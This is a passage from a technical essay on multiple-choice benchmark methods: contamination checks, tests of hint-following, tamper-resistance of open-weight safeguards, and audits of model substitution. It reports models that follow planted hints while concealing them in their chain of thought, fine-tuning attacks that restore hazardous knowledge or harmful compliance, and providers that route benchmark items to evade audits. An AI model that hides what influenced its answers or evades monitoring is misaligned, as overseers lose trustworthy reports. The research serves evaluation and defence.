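If none of 99 shuffles is as probable as the original, $p$ is 0.01. A second version, the sharded rank comparison test, cuts the file into pieces, compares each piece with shuffles of it, and tests whether the published order is more probable on average.

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied the sharded version of the test to 14 models on four benchmarks and flagged OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA because its p-value was below 0.05. This is weak evidence that the model had seen the benchmark, since two or three of the 56 tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if no model had seen any items.

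The test also misses a common kind of leak, where the items reach the training data in no particular order, through quiz sites. The model will then not assign a higher probability to the order in the file. Running the test also requires access to the model's probabilities.

Testers can run a similar check on single items by comparing the probabilities a model gives to different orders of the options. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a model with no preference among them should give the published order the highest probability on about 4% of items. A much higher share would suggest memory, but only if the tester first removes items whose options have a natural order, such as sorted numbers or a final "all of the above", because a model could prefer that order without having seen the items.

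### Comparing public items with rewritten or unpublished ones

If a score depends on memorized wording, it should fall when the wording changes. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU items, and average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. It fell to 54.5% on a version that described key names indirectly instead of stating them. Qwen3-235B dropped from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect version, while GPT-4o gained 9 points on the plain rewording, which it had written.

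These changes are hard to interpret. With 100 items, the standard error of a single score is 4 to 5 points. An indirect description also requires the model to work out what the question is about, so accuracy could fall even without contamination. Some of GPT-4o's versions may also have changed the meaning of the item.

Testers can write new items instead. Reddy and Karmakar report that MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to exclude contaminated items, gave lower scores and ranked models differently. But new items may simply be harder, so testers need reference models to separate difficulty from memorization. If a model falls from 80% on the public items to 70% on the new ones, while reference models with similar public scores fall only to 77%, about 7 points of its drop need an explanation other than difficulty.

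*ConStat* (2024) formalizes this comparison and distinguishes three kinds of inflated score by what makes the advantage disappear:

- In syntax-specific contamination, the advantage disappears when the tester rewords the items.
- In sample-specific contamination, it survives rewording but disappears on new items of the same type.
- In benchmark-specific contamination, it disappears only on a different benchmark for the same ability.

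One of the larger Qwen 1.5 chat models scored 82% on HellaSwag, where chance level is 25%. The method estimated that 6.5 points of that score were benchmark-specific inflation, with a lower 95% bound of 3.7. Such a model could pass any robustness test that only rewords or reorders HellaSwag items. The inflation may also come from practice on similar tasks, without any leaked items.

### Answers found by searching

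When a model can search the web, a tester can read its log to see whether it found the test item. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked how often three Perplexity search agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Each agent took GPQA's full set of 448 four-option items four times, and the agents retrieved a copy in 1.9 to 4.2% of attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions, the share was about 3.4%. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points, which amounts to about half a point on the whole exam because so few questions were affected.

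The check covers only one website, but old exam questions circulate on many. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether the pages an agent retrieved revealed the answer. The table shows their results for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on five medical question sets.

| Item set | Items | Chance level | Items with the answer found | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
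|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 25% | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 25% | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 20% | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 25% | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 10% | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Leaked answers explain only part of the benefit from searching. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 72.5% without search and gained 15 points with it. It got about 95% of the leaked items right. If it would have scored 72.5% on those items without search, the leaks account for roughly 5 of the 15 points. On MedXpertQA, it gained 12 points even though it found leaked answers to only about 1% of the items. The detector may have missed some leaks, since it found only 83% of those that people identified on Medbullets.

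The paper's main claim, that leakage can raise scores by up to 4%, is also weaker than it seems. It comes from 149 medical and biological questions in Humanity's Last Exam and matches the gap between the score on the full set and the score on the questions whose search results contained no suspicious web address. The agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its score by at most 2 points.

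Leak rates vary widely between search tools. On the first 100 MedQA items, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 items, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu for none. Gemini scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score. Valyu seems to draw on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, and its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from those papers.

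In a robustness test, a damaged model that can still search the web may find the same answers as the original and seem undamaged. Results also change when websites change. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. They noticed that websites sometimes list an item's options in a different order, and that an agent may copy the wrong letter before correcting itself a turn or two later.

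### Replacing the correct option with "none of the others"

Another way to test for memorization is to remove the answer text that a model might remember. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in each item with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. In the item about air, the options would be carbon, none of the other answers, oxygen and argon. A model that only associates the question with "nitrogen" has no matching option, while one with knowledge of the subject can reject the other three.

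They ran the test on 13,346 MMLU items and on 950 items from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU and between 25% and 33% on the exams, whose questions have three or four options. The table shows accuracy for six of the 16 models, with each set of questions in its original language.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, "none" | Private exams, original | Private exams, "none" |
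|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops rely most on memory.

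*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published by Bedi, Jiang and colleagues in August 2025, used the same substitution to test six models on items from MedQA. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, the researchers altered 100 items and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was the only correct option. Guessing would score 25% on the four-option version of MedQA and 20% on the five-option version. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* reports drops of about 9 to 16% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, over 25% for GPT-4o, over 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 40% for Llama 3.3-70B. The small sample makes the differences between models uncertain.

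Neither study shows that the models had memorized the items, because a model may do badly with a "none" option for other reasons. A model that could no longer use a memorized answer and guessed instead would score about 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 9% on MMLU, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is rarely right.

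The substitution also makes the item harder. A model can choose nitrogen just by finding it more plausible than the alternatives, but to choose "none" it must be confident that carbon, oxygen and argon are all wrong. Exam writers have doubts about such options, and the writing rules in BenchMarker count "none of the above" as a flaw.

The private exams give the best indication of how much memorization matters, because no model should have seen their items. Accuracy on them still fell by 50%, compared with 57% on MMLU, so most of the drop on MMLU probably has little to do with leaked items. The gap between the two drops may come from contamination or from other differences between the tests.

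The results on the translated versions don't support the memorization explanation. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report larger drops in the original language, where models are more likely to have seen the items, but their averages show slightly larger drops in translation, at 58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU and 50.2% against 49.8% for the exams.

A tester could directly measure whether a model avoids "none of the others" by substituting it for a distractor in some items and for the correct option in others. A model that picks it equally rarely in both cases is ignoring it. Either substitution keeps the correct answer at the same letter, so a model that remembers "B" would still pass unless the tester also reorders the options.

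### Planting an answer on purpose

Researchers also leak answers deliberately to test whether a model reports what influenced its answer. They add a hint that points to a wrong option, count how often the model switches to that option, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Multiple-choice questions suit this experiment because the hint can point to one specific option, and researchers can run the same questions without the hint to measure how often the model chooses that option anyway.

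Emmons and colleagues used such hints on Google's Gemini models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, with 60 GPQA items per model. Dhoot kept only items that the model got right in at least two of four attempts without a hint. Otherwise, a model that didn't know the answer might pick the hinted option by chance and be counted as following the hint.

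A simple hint gives the answer outright, for instance in a metadata tag, while a complex hint requires a calculation. One complex hint gives the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. A second language model judged whether each chain of thought mentioned the simple hint or worked through the calculation.

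All 11 models chose the hinted answer more often with a simple hint than without one, often without saying they had followed the hint. The rate of this concealed following exceeded the baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, and by 38 points for GPT-5.5. On 60 items, 3 points is about two items, so the effect is hardly visible in those two models. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B, and models that followed the hint usually wrote out the calculation.

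Following a hint and concealing it are separate tendencies. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle of the group for concealing them, while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often but was the most likely to conceal them. A test that measured only how often models chose the hinted option would have made Gemini 3 Flash look like the greater concern.

Dhoot cautions that models may have ignored complex hints either because they couldn't decode them or because they had a weaker tendency to use them. In a further experiment, he wrote five kinds of complex hint at three levels of difficulty and asked the models to decode them. Nearly all the models decoded nearly every kind when they could reason in writing, which makes the first explanation less likely.

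Some models could also have followed those hints silently. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for example, could multiply large numbers without a chain of thought. But the rate of concealment stayed below 30% for every pair of model and hint type, even where the model didn't need to write out the calculation. Dhoot suspects that training has taught models to write their reasoning openly, and warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models to evade monitoring.

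## Can multiple-choice tests show whether safeguards survive changes to a model's weights?

Reordering the options or planting a hint leaves the model unchanged. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, users can download them and train them on new text until a safeguard fails. The developer can neither filter what these users type nor recall their copies. Yet *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of such open-weight models test them rigorously with the safeguards removed.

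Some safeguards train a model to refuse harmful requests, while others try to leave it without hazardous knowledge. Multiple-choice items can test the second kind directly, because a model that knows nothing about a topic should score at chance on it. Refusals appear in the model's written responses, which multiple-choice items can't measure, so researchers who test refusals grade those responses and use multiple-choice items only to check that the altered model still works.

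### Measure, alter, measure again

To test a knowledge safeguard, researchers score the unprotected model, the protected model, and the protected model after tampering with its weights. Each time, they use questions on the hazardous topic, usually from WMDP, and general questions, usually from MMLU. The tampering is mostly fine-tuning (further training) on text about the hazardous topic or something unrelated. Some researchers also disturb the model's internal activations without changing its weights.

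If the unprotected model scores $u$ on the hazardous items, the tampered model scores $a$, and the chance level is $c$, then the share of measurable knowledge that tampering makes available is

$$\frac{a-c}{u-c}.$$

A good safeguard keeps this share near zero without lowering the general score. The general score matters because overwriting the weights with noise would resist all tampering but leave the model unusable (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*).

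WMDP is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a low score can also mislead. A safeguard that removed only the facts in the test would lower the score as much as one that also removed the hazardous knowledge.

### A claim of tamper resistance in 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that would survive fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, simulates short attacks on the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. It minimizes

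$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[L_{\text{hazard}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{other}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the simulated attacks. $L_{\text{hazard}}$ is low when the attacked model stays uncertain about hazardous text, $L_{\text{other}}$ is low when the model still handles harmless text well, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance.

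The table shows how TAR and several older methods performed on WMDP's biology items when applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Random guessing would score 25% in the first three columns of scores. The general score comes from MMLU with the related subjects removed, and the scores after tampering are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks. LLMU and RMU are earlier methods for removing knowledge from a trained model.

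| Safeguard | General score | Biology before tampering | Biology after tampering | Share of knowledge available after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 80% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 88% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 22% |

Before tampering, RMU seemed to have removed most of the model's biology knowledge. Fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back, so a tester who stopped scoring before that step would have been badly misled. On the 408 chemistry items, RMU's score rose from 27.5% before tampering to 46.0% after, close to the unprotected model's 47.8%. TAR scored 28.4% before and 27.1% after, but guessing could plausibly produce either score on so few items.

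TAR also lowered the model's general score by 12.6 points, which is 30% of the unprotected model's margin over chance. The average over 26 attacks overstates the protection, since someone who wants the knowledge back needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that TAR held up less reliably against some kinds of fine-tuning, including some that differed from the attacks simulated in training.

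Later tests were less favorable. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reported that tampering can easily undo even defenses designed to resist it. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used TAR as a case study and warned that tests can easily make such defenses look more durable than they are. The next study did not use TAR as a comparison, partly because both papers had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

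### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried a different approach. Instead of removing knowledge from a finished model, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that they had filtered for hazardous biology. The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model collected technical terms from about 15,000 biology papers close to the hazardous topics. After a second check and a test of how specific each term was, 6,178 terms remained.
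2. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.
3. The "strong" filter dropped all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set for the final stage.
4. The "weak" filter treated the main data in the same way, but in the final stage a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, so only 4.96% went.

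Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and every version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation. Filtering hardly changed general ability. On MMLU, where chance is 25%, the unfiltered model scored 44.92%, the weakly filtered one 44.82% and the strongly filtered one 43.21%.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its internal activations when it processes hazardous text. In some models, they combined it with training to resist deliberate disturbances of the activations.

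### Removing items that give themselves away

WMDP's biology items are a poor measure of lost knowledge as they stand, because the options in many items contain clues to the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, so they made two subsets of the items.

To build the robust subset, O'Brien and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B only the answer choices from the 1,273 items. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, about twice the chance level. Llama 3.3's stated training cutoff is December 2023, before WMDP's release in March 2024, so its score probably doesn't come from leaked answers. All three models were right on 405 items. The researchers labeled these as shortcut items and kept the other 868 as the robust subset.

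The verified cloze subset leaves the options out of the prompt and scores each one by the likelihood of its wording, as described in the first section. Some items, such as those with an option like "Both A and C", make no sense in this form. OpenAI's o3 model identified 197 such items, and removing them left 1,076. The cloze subset may still include shortcut items because it comes from the full set.

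Every item has four options, so the chance level is 25% on all four sets in the table.

| Item set | Items | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter | Unfiltered model's margin over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biology items | 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% | 27.8 points |
| Shortcut items | 405 | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% | 48.3 points |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% | 18.2 points |
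| Verified cloze | 1,076 | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% | 11.3 points |

The paper's tables differ slightly from one another. The strongly filtered model, for example, scores 35.37% on the robust subset in another table.

### How much room is left to show a loss

The last column of the table shows how far the unfiltered model's score could fall before reaching chance. On the full set it could fall 27.8 points, but a program that picks the longest option would score only 6.8 points below the model. The model's score could fall 18.2 points, or about 158 items, on the robust subset and 11.3 points, or about 122 items, on the cloze subset.

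That's enough to detect a total loss of knowledge, but a partial loss is harder to detect. If a safeguard removed a fifth of the model's measurable knowledge, the expected fall would be 3.6 points on the robust subset and 2.3 on the cloze subset. These falls are only 1.5 and 1.1 standard errors of the difference between two unpaired scores. Comparing the models item by item would make a partial loss easier to detect.

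A stronger starting model leaves more room for scores to fall. O'Brien and colleagues trained their model only until it passed 50% on the full set, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 64.63% on the robust subset and 46.28% on the cloze subset. But the extra room depends on the format. Google's Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by 9 points on the robust subset and scored slightly lower on the cloze subset, so the cloze format may understate what a model knows.

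The two formats also give different results for how well filtering worked. Both filtered models scored close to chance on cloze items. On the robust subset, they scored about 34%, roughly six standard errors above chance, and had lost only about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance.

Some of the remaining margin may come from clues in the answer options. The published percentages imply that Llama 3.3 70B answered 696 of the 1,273 items correctly without seeing the question. Subtracting the 405 shortcut items leaves 291 correct answers on the robust subset, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2 32B. The robust subset therefore still contains clues, and a filtered model could score about 34% with little hazardous knowledge. However, the filtered models are much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and may be worse at using clues. Testing them without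 the questions would show how much of their score depends on the options.

The results on the shortcut items are harder to explain by clues alone. Filtering cut the score on these items by 17 to 24 points, even though the options still contained the same clues. Perhaps the models used their knowledge of biology to work out which option fitted, as the reasoning models in an earlier section did with school science. If so, dropping the shortcut items removes some evidence of knowledge along with the clues.

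Filtering might also have removed multiple-choice questions from the training data and left the models less used to the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 further multiple-choice documents, after removing any with the flagged biology terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust subset, so the gap stayed at almost 10 points. This means that unfamiliarity with the format can't explain much of the gap.

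### What 10,000 steps of tampering did

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, which the researchers say is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous topics, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

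Filtering protected the models less well when O'Brien and colleagues disturbed their internal activations, which raised scores on the robust subset but not on cloze items. The researchers suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave more protection against this kind of tampering.

Attacks differ in how much text each step contains, so step counts alone don't show how much text an attack used. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack ran for 10,000 steps and covered about 160,000 passages, counting repeats. The largest earlier attacks ran for 500 or 1,000 steps and covered at most about 64,000 passages, based on the maximum figures in O'Brien and colleagues' own survey of earlier work. Their test is still the longest in the survey, but by a smaller margin than the step counts suggest.

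They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the tokens used in the models' original training. They expect that getting good training text would be harder than running the steps.

The filter's list of terms came from papers in a collection that the makers of WMDP assembled, which includes sources for WMDP's items. The filter may therefore have been more thorough at removing the material WMDP tests than at removing other hazardous biology, which would make it look more effective than it is. But the fine-tuning used the same collection, so the attacker had unusually relevant text, which makes the model's resistance more impressive.

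A review cited in *TamperBench*, which the next part covers, found that teams often report that their own defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other teams put the best methods at several hundred. This is another reason for caution about the 10,000-step result, which comes from the team that built the models. That result also covers only models of one size, without chat training, and WMDP leaves out skills, such as using tools, that real misuse might need.

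Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning on harmful requests only slightly better than the unfiltered one. Complying with a request requires no rare facts, so there may be little for a filter to remove.

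### A limit on damage in tests of refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after tampering. It ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had defenses against tampering or related attacks. Eight attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful or harmless data, and one disturbed its internal representations.

A language model gave each response to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing the response was. For each model and attack pair, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, provided that the model's MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. They measured the MMLU-Pro score on 560 questions, where random guessing would get about 11% right.

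For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials with fewer attacks, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

The limit on damage matters because harsh fine-tuning can produce a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Without the limit, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The damaged model's answers scored as harmful, but they would probably give an attacker little help.

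The limit is quite noisy, however. For a model that starts at 45%, a 10% relative fall is 4.5 points. If we treat the scores before and after tampering as unpaired, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55}{560}} \approx 0.030,$$

or 3 points, so the limit is only about 1.5 standard errors. Tampering that did no damage at all would break the limit about 7% of the time. Tampering with a true cost of 7.5 points would pass about 15% of the time, and a search over 40 settings gives luck several chances. If both runs use the same items and correctness changes on a fifth of them, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the limit becomes about 2.4 standard errors.

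This noise probably doesn't threaten the main result, because three kinds of attack averaged more than 0.8 over the 21 models, which a few lucky passes couldn't produce. The noise matters more for comparisons between defenses. The TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the undefended model. A 10% relative fall from 18% is 1.8 points, or ten items, which is less than one standard error. TAR's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but some of that advantage may come from this tighter limit, which could have excluded attacks at random.

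A limit set as a fixed number of points would treat weak and strong models more evenly, and more items would make the scores of both more precise. With 5,600 items, the 4.5-point limit would equal almost five standard errors.

MMLU-Pro also serves as a proxy for other abilities. When its score fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases. These figures don't measure how often another ability fell while the MMLU-Pro score held steady, which is damage the limit would miss.

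A defense can also look effective only because the attack used to test it was weak. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against a deliberately weak attack on Qwen3-8B, and harmfulness after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack of the same type, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defense they tuned this way.

### Ignorant, suppressed or broken?

A protected model that scores 25% on hazardous-topic items might never have learned the material. The safeguard might instead be blocking the use of knowledge still stored in the weights, or the model might be too damaged to answer questions on any topic. The low score is likely to survive determined tampering only in the first case, so a tester needs to know which explanation is right.

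The table shows what we would expect from further tests in each case.

| Why the score is near chance | General items | Hazardous items, with a passage containing the answer | Hazardous items, after fine-tuning on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Normal | High | Still near chance |
| Suppressed knowledge | Normal | Depends on the safeguard | Often rises |
| A broken model | Low | Low | May rise if the training repairs the model |

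General multiple-choice questions are the easiest way to check whether a defense has damaged a model. In TamperBench, the defenses CTRL and T-Vaccine left Llama-3-8B models scoring 7 to 9% on MMLU-Pro. This is slightly below the score expected from guessing, which suggests that many responses contained no valid answer. The researchers read the responses and found that the models often copied from the worked examples in the prompt and sometimes stopped before giving an answer. Ordinary training on the kind of data CTRL uses caused similar damage, so CTRL's method of preparing that data was probably not responsible.

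Reading the responses also shows whether a model has lost the knowledge or only stopped following the answer format. The TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro responses and often wrote out the text of an option instead. When a language model was given the options and graded the responses, TAR's score rose from 18% to 24%. Formatting explains 6 points of its loss, and most of the rest seems to be real damage.

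To test whether models can use information they're given, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 four-option questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then ran the questions with and without the abstracts. Filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt, so they could follow the biology and use the format. Their low scores without it are therefore good evidence that they lacked the facts. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract gave the answer, which shows that the safeguard interfered with how they processed the topic.

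The passage test also shows that a filtered model, though it lacks hazardous knowledge, can still answer from a document that the user or a search tool supplies. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage, all of their defenses failed, including filtering together with circuit breaking.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is the clearest way to tell whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge or has it suppressed. Encyclopedia articles on other subjects teach a model almost nothing about hazardous biology, so if its score on hazardous biology questions rises sharply, it must have already had the knowledge or become better at answering multiple-choice questions. A general multiple-choice test before and after fine-tuning would show how much the format contributes. Fine-tuning on unrelated text suggested that circuit breaking had mostly suppressed the knowledge, while the filtered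 models behaved as if they had never learned it. One failed attack can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, though, since another might succeed. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because users can also manipulate prompts or internal representations with much less effort.

A gain after fine-tuning on hazardous-topic text is harder to interpret, because the text can teach a model the answers as well as uncover them. RMU's rise from 31.2% to 64.9% could in principle be new learning. To check, a tester could fine-tune a filtered model, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, and a suppressed model on the same text and compare how fast their scores rise. If both started with the same design and similar general ability, a much faster rise in the suppressed model would suggest that it had kept the knowledge. RMU's quick recovery looks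 similar, but it happened in a different and stronger model than the filtered ones, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even when a score really improves, the model may not have gained knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on biology documents they had filled with false information, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. Scores on hazardous-topic questions often rose instead. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, and the researchers suspect that exposure to biology vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

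## Can a benchmark score reveal that a provider has swapped or compressed a model?

Most people use models through a provider's interface (an API) and trust the provider about which model wrote the text they receive. But the provider can save money by serving a smaller model, or a quantized copy that stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the interfaces failed an identity check. One was sold as GPT-5 but behaved like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Substitution can also be innocent, for instance when a busy provider reroutes requests to balance its load.

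### The benchmark audit

A customer who suspects a substitution can check with a benchmark:

1. Run the claimed model on trusted hardware to get a reference score. If the weights aren't public, use the developer's published score.
2. Send the same items to the provider, with the same prompt, temperature and rule for reading answers.
3. Flag the provider if the two scores differ by more than repeated runs of the genuine model would.

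Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether MMLU scores would expose 8-bit copies of five open models. They simulated 100 runs for each version by computing the probabilities of the option letters, rescaling them to sum to 1, and drawing an answer to each item at a temperature of 0.5. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over the runs. MMLU's test portion has 14,079 items, and guessing would score 25%.

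| Model | Original | 8-bit copy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.76% ± 0.18 | 62.30% ± 0.19 | −0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.17% ± 0.14 | 77.84% ± 0.15 | −0.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.86% ± 0.12 | 71.89% ± 0.12 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.17% ± 0.12 | 81.99% ± 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.12% ± 0.19 | 58.70% ± 0.18 | −0.42 |

Four of the five differences are too large to be due to chance, since a mean over 100 runs has a standard error of only about 0.02 points. But an auditor with a limited budget may get only one run from the provider. Even if the auditor knew the reference mean exactly and used a 5% false-alarm rate, they would detect the 8-bit Llama-3-70B from one run about 64% of the time and the 8-bit Qwen2-72B about 32% of the time. The 8-bit Gemma would almost always go undetected.

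Those rates also assume that the two setups are otherwise identical. The effect of prompt style on MMLU scores, noted in the first section, is more than ten times the loss from compressing Llama-3-70B. Smaller benchmarks are even less reliable for detecting compression. On the 198 four-option items of GPQA Diamond, the 8-bit Llama-3-70B scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%, so an auditor might have mistaken the compressed copy for the original.

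### How many items would an auditor need?

Suppose that the auditor compares only total scores and treats the two runs as separate samples. To detect a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% level, each model must answer about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

items. For 80% against 79%, this gives about 25,600 items per model, nearly twice the test portion of MMLU. The table applies the formula to that case and to Cai and colleagues' MMLU scores.

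| What the provider serves | Expected scores | Items per model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B instead of Llama-3-70B, on every request | 78.17% and 62.76% | 134 |
| The same swap on one request in ten | 78.17% and 76.63% | 11,600 |
| A model one point worse | 80% and 79% | 25,600 |
| The 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B | 78.17% and 77.84% | 247,000 |

A benchmark's total score works well for detecting that a provider has swapped in a much weaker model for every request. Detection is much harder when the substitute answers only some requests, because the score gap is proportional to the share it answers, and the number of items needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size.

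### Hidden settings and recognised items

An undisclosed temperature gives the provider an innocent explanation for a low score. If a model's option probabilities at temperature 1 are $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ they become

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 and the others have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The model then picks the correct option 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 86% of the time at temperature 0.5. Cai and colleagues found that single benchmark runs are fairly repeatable at temperatures up to 1, so a low score would be useful evidence of a swapped or compressed model if the auditor knew the temperature.

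A dishonest provider can also look for prompts that match published benchmark items and send only those to the genuine model. The auditor would then miss the swap, however many MMLU items they used. Private items avoid this problem, but they have no published scores, so the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to produce a reference score.

### Answers that change while the score stays level

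An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can also compare answers item by item using McNemar's test, which the first section showed is much more sensitive than comparing overall scores. If correctness differs between the two copies on 5% of items, the auditor needs about 3,900 items to detect a one-point drop, instead of 25,600 per model.

Compression often changes far more answers than the total score suggests. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with copies compressed by several methods. The table shows some of their results on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt. "Correctness changed" counts items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The last column also counts changes from one wrong option to another. The options always stayed in the same order, so these changes are separate from the flip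 rate under reordering.

| Model and compression | Original accuracy | Change (points) | Correctness changed | Any change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, 8-bit, GPTQ | 63.17% | −0.01 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| Llama-2-70B, 8-bit, Bitsandbytes | 63.17% | −0.55 | 3.32% | 4.61% |
| Llama-2-70B, 4-bit, Bitsandbytes | 63.17% | −0.78 | 5.65% | 8.08% |
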